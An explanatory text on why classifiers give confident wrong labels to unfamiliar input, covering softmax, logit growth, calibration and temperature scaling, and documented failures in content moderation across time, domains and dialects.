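Unfamiliar text often contains more unseen words, but they may not cause all the extra errors. Counts published in *Robust Generalization Strategies for Morpheme Glossing in an Endangered Language Documentation Context* (Ginn and Palmer, 2023) make it possible to check. Ginn and Palmer trained a model on Uspanteko, a Mayan language, to label each *morpheme*, the smallest unit of meaning in a word, with its grammatical function. English "parcels" has two morphemes, "parcel" and the plural "s". The training text was stories and histories, while the OOD text was personal anecdotes and advice, which use "I" and "you" far more.

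The model mislabelled 15.4% of morphemes in new sentences from the familiar genres and 24.9% in the unfamiliar ones, a gap of 9.5 points. Ginn and Palmer counted the errors on morphemes that never occurred in training, and subtracting these from the totals gives the errors on known morphemes.

| | Stories and histories (ID) | Anecdotes and advice (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen morphemes | 376 of 527 wrong (71%) | 854 of 1,322 wrong (65%) |
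| Known morphemes | 1,534 of 11,861 wrong (13%) | 2,593 of 12,496 wrong (21%) |
| All morphemes | 1,910 of 12,388 wrong (15.4%) | 3,447 of 13,818 wrong (24.9%) |

Errors on unseen morphemes made up 3.0 points of the in-distribution error rate and 6.2 points of the out-of-distribution rate, so they account for 3.2 of the 9.5 extra points, about a third. The unfamiliar genres contained more than twice as many unseen morphemes as the familiar ones, but an unseen morpheme was no harder to label there.

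The other 6.3 points came from morphemes that appeared in the training data. The model got these wrong 13% of the time in stories and histories and 21% of the time in anecdotes and advice. A known morpheme can have a different function in a new context, much as "bricked" can describe a patio paved with bricks or a phone that no longer works.

The proportions would differ in other tasks. This model labels every unit separately, so each unseen morpheme is another chance for error, whereas a classifier that gives one label to a whole message can often rely on the surrounding words. Adding the unseen morphemes to this model's vocabulary could have closed at most about a third of the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar text.

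## Why unfamiliar input can get a confident wrong label

A classifier often assigns high confidence to a request that nobody planned for. Low confidence would be more useful, because the surrounding software could then send the message to a person. The softmax function, the size of the logits, the features that training rewards and the way developers check confidence all contribute to this problem, and fixing one can leave the others in place.

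### No share for "none of these"

Softmax probabilities always sum to 1 and depend only on the gaps between logits, so a label can get high confidence even when it fits the input poorly. The parcel message's logits of 4.0, 0.5 and 0.2 give a confidence of 0.95. Logits of −6.0, −9.5 and −9.8 have the same gaps and would give the same confidence, but they could come from a message that fits delivery badly and the other two labels even worse.

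Language models that classify from a prompt have the same restriction when a program limits them to the listed labels. Suppose a model reads "Please delete my account" and gives a probability of 0.0004 to "billing", 0.00002 to "delivery" and 0.00001 to "returns". Almost all the remaining probability goes to words that might begin a sentence like "This request doesn't fit". The program discards everything except the three labels and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, so "billing" ends up with 0.93. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, note that limiting the output this way can force a choice among tokens that are all extremely unlikely.

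Decision models take a list of options with each question, so their labels are more flexible than the router's. But their probabilities still cover exactly the options in the request, as *Typed Decision Models* (2026) points out. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) tested three such models on lists with every correct option removed. One task was to pick passages that support the answer to a question. Another was to pick which of ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a state had violated, in cases where it had violated none. Munot then added a "none of the above" option to the lists.

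| Model | Passages: mean confidence without "none" | Passages: chose "none" when offered | Articles: mean confidence without "none" | Articles: chose "none" when offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 0.61 | 84% | 0.83 | 37% |
| Liquid d1 | 0.67 | 88% | 0.87 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.65 | 79% | 0.87 | 17% |

An even split over ten articles would give each a confidence of 0.10, so 0.83 or more is a strong preference for one article. GPT-6 Luna Decisions refused to answer for 46% of the lists that Munot filled with randomly chosen options, and a caller who gets a refusal at least knows that something is wrong. JEV and Liquid d1 answered every list.

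Adding a "none" option solved most of the problem for the passages but very little of it for the court cases, so the lack of that option can't be the whole explanation. The facts of a human-rights case probably resemble those of real violations even when the court finds no violation, and a model that responds to this resemblance will assign an article instead of "none".

The wording of the option may matter too. *Agentic Clustering* (2026), which describes how to build label lists with language models, gave its classifier an "out of scope" label, described as being for texts "genuinely outside the taxonomy, not just a poor fit". The classifier gave this label to 891 of 1,000 out-of-scope requests to a digital assistant and to only 96 of 4,500 requests that had a label. That is much better than JEV's 21.5% on the contact-centre calls, although the two tests used different models and different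 text.

### Larger logits without more evidence

Doubling the logits of the parcel message to 8.0, 1.0 and 0.4 raises the confidence from 0.95 to 0.999. A customer can do this by accidentally pasting the same message twice, because in a word-count classifier with no bias, every word adds its weight each time it occurs. The second copy contains no new evidence about which team should deal with the email.

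Training also tends to enlarge the logits. It usually works by reducing the *cross-entropy loss*, which for one message is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct label. At p = 0.95 the loss is 0.051, and at p = 0.999 it is about 0.001. The loss never reaches zero, so even after the router labels an email correctly, training can reduce the loss further by widening the gaps between the logits. Mislabelled training emails counteract this, because larger gaps increase their loss, but a large network may eventually fit nearly all its training emails, including mislabelled ones.

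*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracked language models during *fine-tuning* (further training on a particular task). Between passes through the data, the probabilities the models gave their own answers often rose while the quality of those answers fell. The models wrote answers rather than choosing labels, but classifiers built on language models go through the same kind of training.

### Features that only tell the known classes apart

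Large logits would do less harm if unfamiliar messages landed near the *decision boundary*, where the top two labels have equal logits, but nothing in ordinary training puts them there. Training adjusts the classifier to use only the differences that help separate billing, delivery and returns in the training emails.

Suppose a simple version of the router scores each label by adding up one weight per word. Most training emails that mention an "account" are about billing. The word "delete" is rare and appears equally often in emails for all three teams, such as requests to delete an old address, so it gets no weight.

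| | Billing | Delivery | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| please | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| delete | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| my | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| account | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Logit | 3.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The classifier labels the request as billing with a confidence of 0.93. The word that makes this a new kind of request has no effect, because it didn't help sort the old ones. "Account" alone would get a confidence of 0.94, slightly more than the whole sentence.

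The weights are right for the training emails, where "account" is a good sign of billing. A developer who tested only on emails from the same source would have no reason to change them, and more emails of the same three kinds would confirm them. The router would need examples of other requests that mention accounts before "delete" could become informative.

### Questions cut down to one word

An experiment from 2018 showed how little of a text some neural networks need to stay confident. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, removed words from an input one at a time, always keeping the model's answer the same. They called this *input reduction*. The importance of word i is the confidence the model loses without it:

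importance of word i = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

Here f(y | x) is the model's probability for its original answer y, given the input x. Computing each word's importance directly takes one run of the model per word, so they estimated it from gradients, which describe how the output responds to small changes in each word's embedding. They deleted one of the least important words at each step, and tried several orders of deletion to find the shortest input that still got the original answer.

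In the best-known example of input reduction, a model reads a short paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla and is asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It correctly answers "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. When input reduction cuts the question down to "did", the model gives the same answer and its confidence rises to 0.91.

The shortened questions averaged 2.3 words for this reading task. The shortened sentences averaged 1.5 words for natural language inference, where Feng and colleagues shortened only one of the two sentences. They then took 200 examples per task that the models had answered correctly and gave people either the full or the shortened versions. By design, the models gave the same answers to both versions. The last column covers a repair the researchers tried afterwards.

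| Task | People, full input | People, shortened input | People, shortened input after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| Inference: one sentence follows from the other | 76.4% | 27.7% | 32.4% |
| Inference: neither follows nor contradicts | 55.4% | 52.7% | 50.5% |
| Inference: contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% | 63.9% |
| Questions about pictures | 76.1% | 40.6% | 51.9% |

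(The reading comprehension figures are F1 scores out of 100.) People saw the same paragraphs and pictures as the models, so that context can't explain why the models' confidence stayed high. When people chose between these shortened versions and equally long versions made by deleting words at random, they picked each about equally often in most comparisons.

Overfitting explains only part of this. Inputs could be shortened in the same way for versions of the reading model saved early in training, before it had much chance to inflate its logits. Shared features of the training data probably matter more. Feng and colleagues gave 150 of the shortened inference sentences to a second network with a different design, and it returned the same label as the first for 81.3% of them. With three possible labels, two unrelated models would agree far less often. Inference data is known to contain shortcuts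 that let a model do fairly well by reading only one of the two sentences.

The repair was to train the models to be unsure about the fragments. *Entropy*, H, measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, and it is highest when all of them get the same share. Further training maximised

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

where the first sum covers ordinary examples, the second covers shortened ones (x̃), and λ sets the balance. Accuracy on ordinary examples hardly changed. The shortest version of the Tesla question became "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52, and the average shortened question grew from 2.3 words to 5.0. Training on randomly shortened inputs didn't have this effect.

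The repair was only partial. In the inference task, shortened sentences still averaged 2.2 words, and people still did much worse on shortened questions than on full ones. The networks also predate BERT, and the search looked for fragments that kept each answer, so a developer can't use the experiment to estimate how often real customers' messages have the same effect. It does show that a network can give a confident answer without relying on the words a person would need.

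### What happens far from the training data

Networks whose units use the ReLU function can be highly confident far from their training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, under a mild condition, multiplying almost any input vector by a growing number makes the network's confidence tend to 1.

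The proof starts from the fact that each ReLU unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its input through unchanged. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is one linear formula plus constants. The inputs that share a pattern form a *linear region*. A network with N units has at most 2ᴺ patterns, so the number of regions is finite.

The points αx lie on a straight ray from the origin. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of a region stays inside it, so the ray can't leave a region and come back later. With finitely many regions to pass through, the ray must enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of label k is

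fₖ(αx) = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ and aₖ are fixed numbers for that region. Every logit now changes at a constant rate. Unless two labels tie for the highest rate, one logit pulls ahead of the others by an amount that grows with α, and its probability approaches 1. The mild condition is that no two labels have the same vₖ in a region, which rules out ties for almost every direction.

Here is a made-up case with three labels, whose logits in the last region are 0.3α, 0.1α + 1 and 0:

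| α | Logits | Top label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 1.1, 0 | Second | 0.56 |
| 10 | 3, 2, 0 | First | 0.71 |
| 20 | 6, 3, 0 | First | 0.95 |
| 40 | 12, 5, 0 | First | 0.999 |

The network's confidence is lowest near the origin. As the input moves away from the origin, the label changes and the confidence rises, even though there are no training examples in that region.

Hein and colleagues measured how much they had to scale up images of random noise before image classifiers labeled them with 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and between 8 and 29 for three other datasets. Training networks to be unsure about noise greatly lowered their confidence on ordinary noise images, but large enough factors still produced 99.9% confidence.

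A *radial basis function* (RBF) network behaves in the opposite way. It stores training points x₁ to x_N and computes each logit from the distances to them:

fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

The weights αₖₗ come from training, and γ sets how quickly the influence of a stored point fades. For an input far from every stored point, all the terms are close to zero, so all the logits are too. The softmax function then gives each label nearly the same probability, about 0.33 for the shop's three labels. High confidence on distant inputs is therefore a consequence of the network's design and isn't inevitable in a classifier.

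However, an RBF network might not catch "Please delete my account". The guarantee applies only to inputs far enough from every training point, and a short, polite message about an account may be close to several billing emails.

### Why the theorem doesn't settle the matter for text

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues point out that even images don't meet this condition, because pixel values have a maximum. Text comes closest to meeting it when a ReLU network reads raw word counts, because repeating a message twenty times multiplies its vector by twenty.

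A transformer gets its token embeddings from a finite table. A customer can choose which rows to use by choosing words, but can't multiply a row by 40, and a limit of 512 tokens makes the number of possible messages finite, though very large. Transformers also contain operations that aren't piecewise linear, and they repeatedly rescale their internal vectors, usually with *layer normalisation* (layer norm). Layer norm subtracts the mean of a vector's numbers from each number and divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies the results by learned values γ and adds learned values β.

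Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, work out what this does to the final output. If a layer norm comes right before the output layer, the vector h that the output layer reads satisfies

‖h‖ ≤ ‖γ‖∞ √d + ‖β‖

where d is the number of entries in h and ‖γ‖∞ is the largest absolute value in γ. The output then has a limit for any input. Layer norms inside the network aren't enough by themselves, because transformers also carry unnormalised vectors past them and add these back in.

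A limit on the logits does little to prevent overconfidence. For example, if h has 768 entries, with every γ equal to 1 and every β equal to 0, its length is at most √768, or about 27.7. If the weight vectors of two labels differ by a vector of length 0.25, the gap between their logits can reach 6.9, which allows a confidence of 0.999. The confidence can't tend to 1 as it does in the theorem, but it can still be high enough for a silent error.

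Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, reach a similar result for infinitely wide networks. A single layer norm anywhere in such a network keeps its expected output within a limit after training, however far the input is from the data. Without one, some training sets make the output grow without limit. In their small experiments, ordinary networks continued whatever trend they had at the edge of the data, while those with a layer norm levelled off. Both papers study networks that predict numbers rather than classes. If a classifier's logits levelled off, its confidence would stay at whatever value it had reached, which could be 0.4 or 0.999.

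Layer norm may also limit confidence on familiar text. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that GPT-2 models became more overconfident after researchers removed layer norm, and that a few "confidence neurons" lost most of their effect. These neurons change all logits by about the same amount, which doesn't affect the softmax output. But they also lengthen the hidden vector, so the layer norm that follows shrinks the vector's other components, which narrows the gaps between the logits.

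None of this proves that a transformer will be confident about unfamiliar text, or that it won't be. That takes measurements.

### Calibration that doesn't carry over

Developers who worry about confidence usually check calibration on held-out in-distribution (ID) data. A common measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which groups answers into bins by confidence and takes the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. It is 0 when mean confidence equals accuracy in every bin.

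A calibration result depends on the mix of messages as well as on the classifier. Suppose the router labels 1,000 emails with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 950 right, which is perfect calibration. The shop then changes its privacy policy and receives 200 requests to delete an account, and the router labels them all wrong with the same confidence. Now 950 of 1,200 labels are right, or 79%, although the router hasn't changed. For the 200 new emails alone, the expected calibration error (ECE) equals the mean confidence, 0.95, because accuracy is zero.

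The human-rights cases come close to this example. When exactly one of the ten articles was the right answer, the three decision models in Munot's tests had an excellent ECE of 0.01 to 0.03. When none was right and the list had no "none" option, every answer was wrong, so their ECE equaled their mean confidence of 0.83 to 0.87. The companies' training data isn't public, so "ID" and "OOD" don't strictly apply, but the two sets differ in whether the right label is on the list, which is the difference that matters under semantic shift.

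Background shift does less damage, but it still does a good deal. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two transformers, tabularisai and XLM-EMO, to label social-media posts as joy, sadness, anger or fear. They trained a separate version on each dataset and tested it on that dataset and on the others, which used the same four labels but came from other platforms or languages.

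They also tried *temperature scaling*, which divides all logits by one number T, the temperature, chosen to make confidence match accuracy on labelled examples. The average T for these two models was 2.8, a large correction. Dividing by 2.8 would cut the router's confidence in the parcel message from 0.95 to 0.65.

| ECE | tabularisai | XLM-EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset, no correction | 0.129 | 0.134 |
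| Other datasets, no correction | 0.226 | 0.195 |
| Same dataset, T fitted on that dataset | 0.047 | 0.052 |
| Other datasets, T fitted on the dataset tested | 0.059 | 0.059 |

The last row requires labelled examples of the new text, which a developer won't have when the text first arrives. Fitting the temperature on the original dataset reduced the error on the others only to between 0.10 and 0.12. That is roughly half the uncorrected error, so in-distribution calibration helped here, but it is still about twice the error the developer would have measured on the original dataset. Some of the difference may come from the labels, since each dataset had its own annotators and guidelines.

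A temperature also doesn't help tell one message from another. With T = 2.8, confidence for "Please delete my account" falls from 0.93 to 0.62, close to the parcel message's 0.65. Feng and colleagues make the same objection to using a temperature to lower confidence on their one-word questions, because it adjusts confidence as a whole without singling out the inputs that deserve less.

Correcting a model's confidence can make its calibration worse. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) tested a decision model called Laya on 1,065 texts written and labelled by language models. Laya was overconfident on questions with twelve options, with a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 72%, and slightly underconfident on those with three to five. The two errors partly cancelled, giving an overall expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.073. Applying one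 temperature to all questions raised the ECE to 0.173 because the two groups needed opposite corrections.

Fitting a temperature for each group worked better, as long as the test texts came from the same pool. Khan and Misri repeated the procedure on 33 versions of the model. The correction improved calibration for 31 versions when they fitted and tested on random parts of the pool, but for only 21 when they tested on one of the pool's seven datasets and fitted on the other six. They also cite Teke (2026), who found that temperature scaling improved a Turkish model's calibration on the development data but raised the error on new customer-support questions from 0.027 to 0.045.

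Prompted language models can also be poorly calibrated, as fine-tuned models can. Cook and Song measured the label probabilities of prompted models on five public classification datasets. Nine models with about 4 billion parameters or more chose the right label 72% of the time on average, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.22 when the program scored each label by adding up its tokens' log-probabilities. Claiming 100% confidence in every answer would have given an ECE of 0.28, which is only modestly worse. Results varied widely, and one model, Qwen 3.5 9B, reached 0.05 with a different way of combining the token probabilities.

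Asking the models to state their confidence in words, on a five-step scale, lowered the average ECE to 0.15. But the stated confidence was worse than the token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.64 compared with 0.76. So a system with better-calibrated confidence can still be less useful for deciding which messages a person should check.

These datasets have been public for years and weren't chosen to be unfamiliar, so the results describe prompted models under fairly easy conditions. A prompted classifier also has no training set for its task, so a developer who wants to calibrate it has to collect and label messages first, and those can only be the kinds customers have already sent.

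## Silent errors in classifiers in use

Researchers can measure overconfidence because they have the correct labels for their test inputs. When the shop's router sends "Please delete my account" to billing with a confidence of 0.93, the message has no correct label attached, and the people and programs that handle it afterwards have little reason to look for one.

### What happens to a misrouted message

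The message joins the billing queue with the label "billing" and no confidence score. A clerk finds no unpaid invoice, assumes that the customer wants to stop a subscription, sends the standard reply about cancelling payments and closes the case, but the account still exists. The customer may find out weeks later, when a newsletter arrives, and a complaint about newsletters is unlikely to lead anyone to discover the router's mistake.

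The shop's monthly report counts the message as a billing enquiry. If deletion requests become common, managers see a busy billing team and may hire more billing staff.

A year later, the developers retrain the router, using the team that dealt with each email as its label. Billing dealt with this deletion request, so it becomes an example of a billing email. The test set comes from the same records, so the new router is marked correct for sending deletion requests to billing and wrong for sending them anywhere else. The clerk could have prevented this by correcting the label. Forwarding the email to a colleague who can delete accounts would have helped the customer but left the wrong label in the records.

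Overall accuracy also hides these errors. Suppose 20 of the shop's 2,000 daily messages are deletion requests, and the router mislabels all of them but labels 95% of the other messages correctly. Its overall accuracy is then 94.05% instead of 95%. A supervisor who checks 200 random messages a month would expect to see about two deletion requests, and chance alone can move the accuracy of such a small sample by three points either way. Checking only messages with a confidence below 0.6 would find none of the deletion requests.

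Most evidence about such errors therefore comes from researchers who have labels for both familiar and unfamiliar text, or from documents that insiders leak.

### New subjects and formats

One of the largest recent losses comes from PAN 2026, a set of text analysis competitions. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes a task in which a program reads a request to an AI system and the system's written reasoning, then decides whether the reasoning is safe or unsafe. Scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. Validation used held-out data of the same kind as the training data, but the organisers' test set was different.

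| Classifier | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual transformer | 0.834 | 0.448 |
| Weighted word counts | 0.793 | 0.500 |
| Search for phrases that refuse a request | 0.624 | 0.350 |
| Decision trees using 28 features | 0.502 | 0.362 |

Random guessing would score about 0.5 if the two labels were equally common, so XLM-RoBERTa had learned almost nothing that worked on the test set. A developer choosing a model by validation score would have picked XLM-RoBERTa.

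The training texts were in one language and were typically 8,000 to 12,000 characters long. The test texts averaged 424 characters and were in more than 15 languages. All four classifiers lost accuracy, which suggests the cause was the change in data rather than a quirk of one model. But length and language changed together, and nobody tested them separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. A cut-off between "safe" and "unsafe" that worked for long texts may also have worked poorly for short ones. Noisy test labels can't explain most of the loss, because the winning team scored 0.75 on the same test. Condrey doesn't report how confident XLM-RoBERTa was in its wrong answers.

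In Condrey's other classification task, which was to tell AI-written solutions from human ones, the classifier lost a clue that had been strong in training and gave no warning. All the training problems were mathematical, while 84% of the test set came from other fields, mainly business. Condrey's feature for the phrase "Final Answer:" was active in 93.6% of the training solutions but in none of the test solutions. The feature took its default value for every test solution, and the classifier still returned labels based on the remaining clues. It scored 0.97 in validation and 0.69 on the test. Condrey then added measures of vocabulary richness, which depend less on the subject. They raised the validation score by 0.172 but the test score by only 0.009.

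Detectors of AI-written text also had trouble with new subjects in a larger experiment. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) used texts from ten domains, including news, stories and scientific writing. To produce the AI-written texts, thirty language models each continued human texts from the first 30 words. The researchers trained detectors on all ten domains, then tested them on new texts from those domains and on texts from four others, where the AI-written texts came from GPT-4 and GPT-5.6-sol. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks AI-written texts above human ones.

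| Detector | Macro F1, familiar | Macro F1, new | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer, a transformer for long texts | 0.907 | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.892 |
| Linear classifier using 284 language features | 0.832 | 0.811 | 0.969 | 0.883 |
| FastText, based on averaged word embeddings | 0.741 | 0.605 | 0.776 | 0.634 |

Longformer and the linear classifier ranked the new texts about equally well, yet their F1 scores differ by 11 points. This suggests that Longformer lost much of its F1 because its cut-off was wrong for the new texts. El Attar and colleagues note that scores can shift relative to the cut-off in this way. Correcting the cut-off, like setting a temperature, requires labelled examples of the new texts. Longformer's AUROC also fell, so the cut-off explains only part of the drop in performance.

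The new texts differed in both subject and AI model. To look at subject alone, El Attar and colleagues trained the linear classifier on nine domains and tested it on the tenth. The average macro F1 was 0.800, compared with 0.903 for classifiers trained and tested on a single domain. The score fell by 23 points for one collection of short stories but rose by one point for scientific writing. These results are good evidence that unfamiliar domains lowered the average score, although the two sets of classifiers also had different amounts of training data. The researchers didn't report how confident the classifier was when it chose the wrong label.

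Some people deliberately look for inputs that are unfamiliar to chatbot safety filters. Condrey cites tests by Young (2025) in which the performance of leading filters fell from 91% to 34% on new kinds of attack, and research by Liu and colleagues (2025) that found such filters poorly calibrated. Attackers keep the inputs that work, so this drop is a poor guide to how often ordinary requests cause errors.

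### The passage of time

Several kinds of change may affect a router trained on last year's emails at the same time. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, distinguish covariate shift from *label shift*, a change in how common each label is, and *concept drift*, a change in which label a given text should get. If the shop has more problems with its courier one winter, the share of delivery emails goes up, which is label shift.

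Holzinger and Colletti trained models on data up to a certain date and then tested them on each earlier and later period. The three tasks covered product reviews, photographs, and scientific papers from 2000 to 2025, which the models sorted into seven subject categories. Across these tasks, models that relied on narrow, highly distinctive clues were the most accurate on data from the training period and lost accuracy fastest afterwards. Pretrained models whose internal layers stayed fixed during training started with lower accuracy and declined more slowly. A developer who compares models only on held-out data from the training period may therefore choose the one that will lose accuracy fastest, much as in Condrey's competition.

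Hate-speech classifiers seem especially prone to this, because insults change quickly. *HALTT* (2026) cites studies from 2020 and 2022 in which such classifiers were much less accurate on text from well outside their training period. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray et al., 2025) tested 20 newer models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o was the best overall, but its F1 score on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60 over those years, while its score on other posts stayed at about 0.74.

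The obvious reading is that GPT-4o missed more and more hateful posts as the language changed. The published scores don't support it. FLAN-T5-small, a much weaker model, failed to identify a single hateful post in any year, yet its F1 on non-hateful posts rose from 0.67 to 0.83. A model that calls everything non-hateful has an F1 of

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

on those posts, where p is their share of the total. The share must therefore have risen from about 50% to about 71%. Given those shares, GPT-4o's scores imply that it caught about 81% of hateful posts in both 2017 and 2022. It wrongly flagged about 31% of the other posts in 2017 and 36% in 2022. Most of the fall in F1 is a label shift. Hateful posts became rarer, so wrongly flagged posts made up more of what the model flagged.

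This calculation is approximate, and it doesn't rule out real drift in other models. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suspect that the models relied on old associations, such as "gammon" as a kind of ham, and missed newer ones, such as its use as a political insult. They didn't try to separate the causes. GPT-4o's training data also ran to October 2023, so it included some text from the same period as the later posts.

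A second experiment by the same researchers isolates the effect of new words much better. It used 341 pairs of sentences from NEO-BENCH with the same meaning, one using a recent word and the other an ordinary one. Six of the 20 models changed their label for more than 10% of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so for 9.4%. Perspective API, a widely used commercial moderation service, changed only 2.9% and had the highest macro F1 on these sentences. The new word is the likely cause of each change, though a changed label isn't always wrong. Neither experiment measured confidence, so it is unknown whether reviewing uncertain cases would have caught these errors.

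### Dialect

A dialect would be a background shift in the shop's inbox. Many audits have found that moderation software gives higher toxicity scores to posts in African American English. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran toxic-bert, a public classifier built on BERT, on 10,000 tweets in that dialect and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for the African American English tweets and 0.148 for the others.

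These are the classifier's own scores, so Ghimire measured something close to confidence. The comparison is weaker evidence about errors, because a language model had sorted the tweets by dialect, nobody had labelled them for toxicity, and Ghimire assumed they were all harmless. The two groups of tweets may also have differed in subject or in how often they contained insults. The typical tweet in African American English scored only about 0.05, so a smaller number of tweets with high scores must have raised the average.

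Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, avoided these problems by keeping the content the same. They had GPT-5.4 translate harmless and harmful image-generator prompts each into five varieties of English, then tested filters that screen such prompts. The table shows how often NSFW-T, a filter based on a small relative of BERT, flagged the harmless prompts.

| Variety of English | Harmless prompts flagged |
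|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% |
| Chicano | 43.8% |
| African American | 32.4% |
| Indian | 15.7% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% |

One prompt describes a photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on the sheets. NSFW-T gave it a toxicity score of 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American English, so its confidence fell from 0.93 in the right label to 0.69 in the wrong one. A system that sent every prediction with confidence below 0.7 to a person would have caught this error. On average, the toxicity scores of harmless prompts rose by 0.23 for Chicano English and 0.14 for African American English.

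OpenAI's moderation service erred in the opposite direction. It caught 30.0% of the harmful prompts in standard English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. Users are less likely to notice this kind of error because a missed prompt doesn't trigger a refusal.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the filters reacted to strange text in general. They added random typos to each standard prompt until it was as far from the original as the dialect version was, measured by the embeddings of CLIP, a model that represents text and images. The effects of the typos and the dialects differed by up to 28 points. Jamaican English also led to fewer false alarms than standard English. Neither result fits the idea that filters classify text as toxic just because it is unfamiliar. The typo test is limited, though, because two prompts that are equally distant in CLIP's embeddings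 may not be equally unfamiliar to NSFW-T.

The dialect wording clearly caused the labels to change, because nothing else in the prompts was meant to differ, and when another model translated them back into standard English, their content and toxicity were nearly the same as the originals'. A lack of dialect training data is a likely reason for the filters' reactions, since a version of NSFW-T trained on equal shares of all six varieties no longer had the problem. But the dialect prompts are machine translations, and real speakers may write prompts differently.

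A classifier can also penalise a dialect that its training data contains. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a 2019 finding by Sap and colleagues that widely used hate-speech datasets linked African American English with toxic labels. Classifiers trained on this data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect as offensive. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The classifiers had learned mistakes in the labels. Because the dialect was not out-of-distribution, even a perfect detector of unfamiliar text would not have flagged these tweets.

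Another kind of false alarm occurs when a classifier gives too much weight to familiar words. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found many of these errors in commercial moderation services, which wrongly flagged sentences that name a group, with words such as "gays" or "islam", or that argue against hate speech. Some of the wrongly flagged sentences contained slurs that members of the insulted group use among themselves.

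### Wrongly removed Arabic posts

Content moderation on Facebook and Instagram is the best-documented case of such errors in practice. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, writes that Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. EFF takes this widely cited figure from internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company.

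News organisations that saw redacted copies describe the 77% figure in conflicting ways. WIRED's *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* (2021) traces it to a December 2020 review of moderation in the Middle East and North Africa, and says that algorithms wrongly flagged posts 77% of the time. A Facebook spokesperson told WIRED that the figure was wrong and that the company had seen no evidence of such poor performance. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press story, gives 77% as the error rate of human moderators. Neither article gives the number of posts examined or says how the reviewers decided which flags were wrong.

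The percentage is also ambiguous, because it could be the share of flagged posts that are harmless or the share of harmless posts that are deleted. In a hypothetical set of a million Arabic posts, 1,000 promote terrorism and a classifier catches 800 of those. Under the first meaning, it flags about 3,480 posts, including about 2,680 harmless ones, or 0.3% of all the harmless posts. Under the second, it deletes about 769,000 harmless posts. The first meaning is far more plausible and fits WIRED's wording, but readers could easily take EFF's sentence to mean the second.

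The errors in this example may have another explanation. When real violations are rare, a classifier that wrongly flags only three in a thousand harmless posts can be wrong in most of its flags, even if all the input is familiar. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more violations.

Unfamiliar dialects are still a plausible cause. Spoken Arabic varies so much that speakers of some dialects cannot understand each other. According to WIRED, employees wrote in a 2020 document that the company barely had enough content to train and maintain its Arabic classifier, and that a lead engineer thought separate systems for the dialects were impossible. Nobody compared the classifier's errors on familiar and unfamiliar dialects, and none of the articles reports its confidence scores.

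Human reviewers have made similar mistakes. In 2020, Facebook barred Hosam El Sokkari, a former head of the BBC's Arabic service, from livestreaming because of a 2017 post in Egyptian Arabic that criticised a conservative Muslim cleric. An algorithm had flagged the post as promoting terrorism, and human reviewers had agreed. An internal investigation later found that reviewers had been wrong in 90% of the actions they took against a set of his posts. Most of the company's Arabic reviewers worked in Casablanca, far from speakers of Egyptian Arabic. A test that used the reviewers' decisions as the right answers would have counted the algorithm's decision on El Sokkari's post as correct.

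Policy also accounts for some removals. MPR News reports that merely mentioning a group on Facebook's list of dangerous organisations could be grounds for taking down a post, even if the post was satire or criticism. A classifier that flagged such a post would be correct under the rule, so the removal would count as an error only if judged by the rule's purpose.

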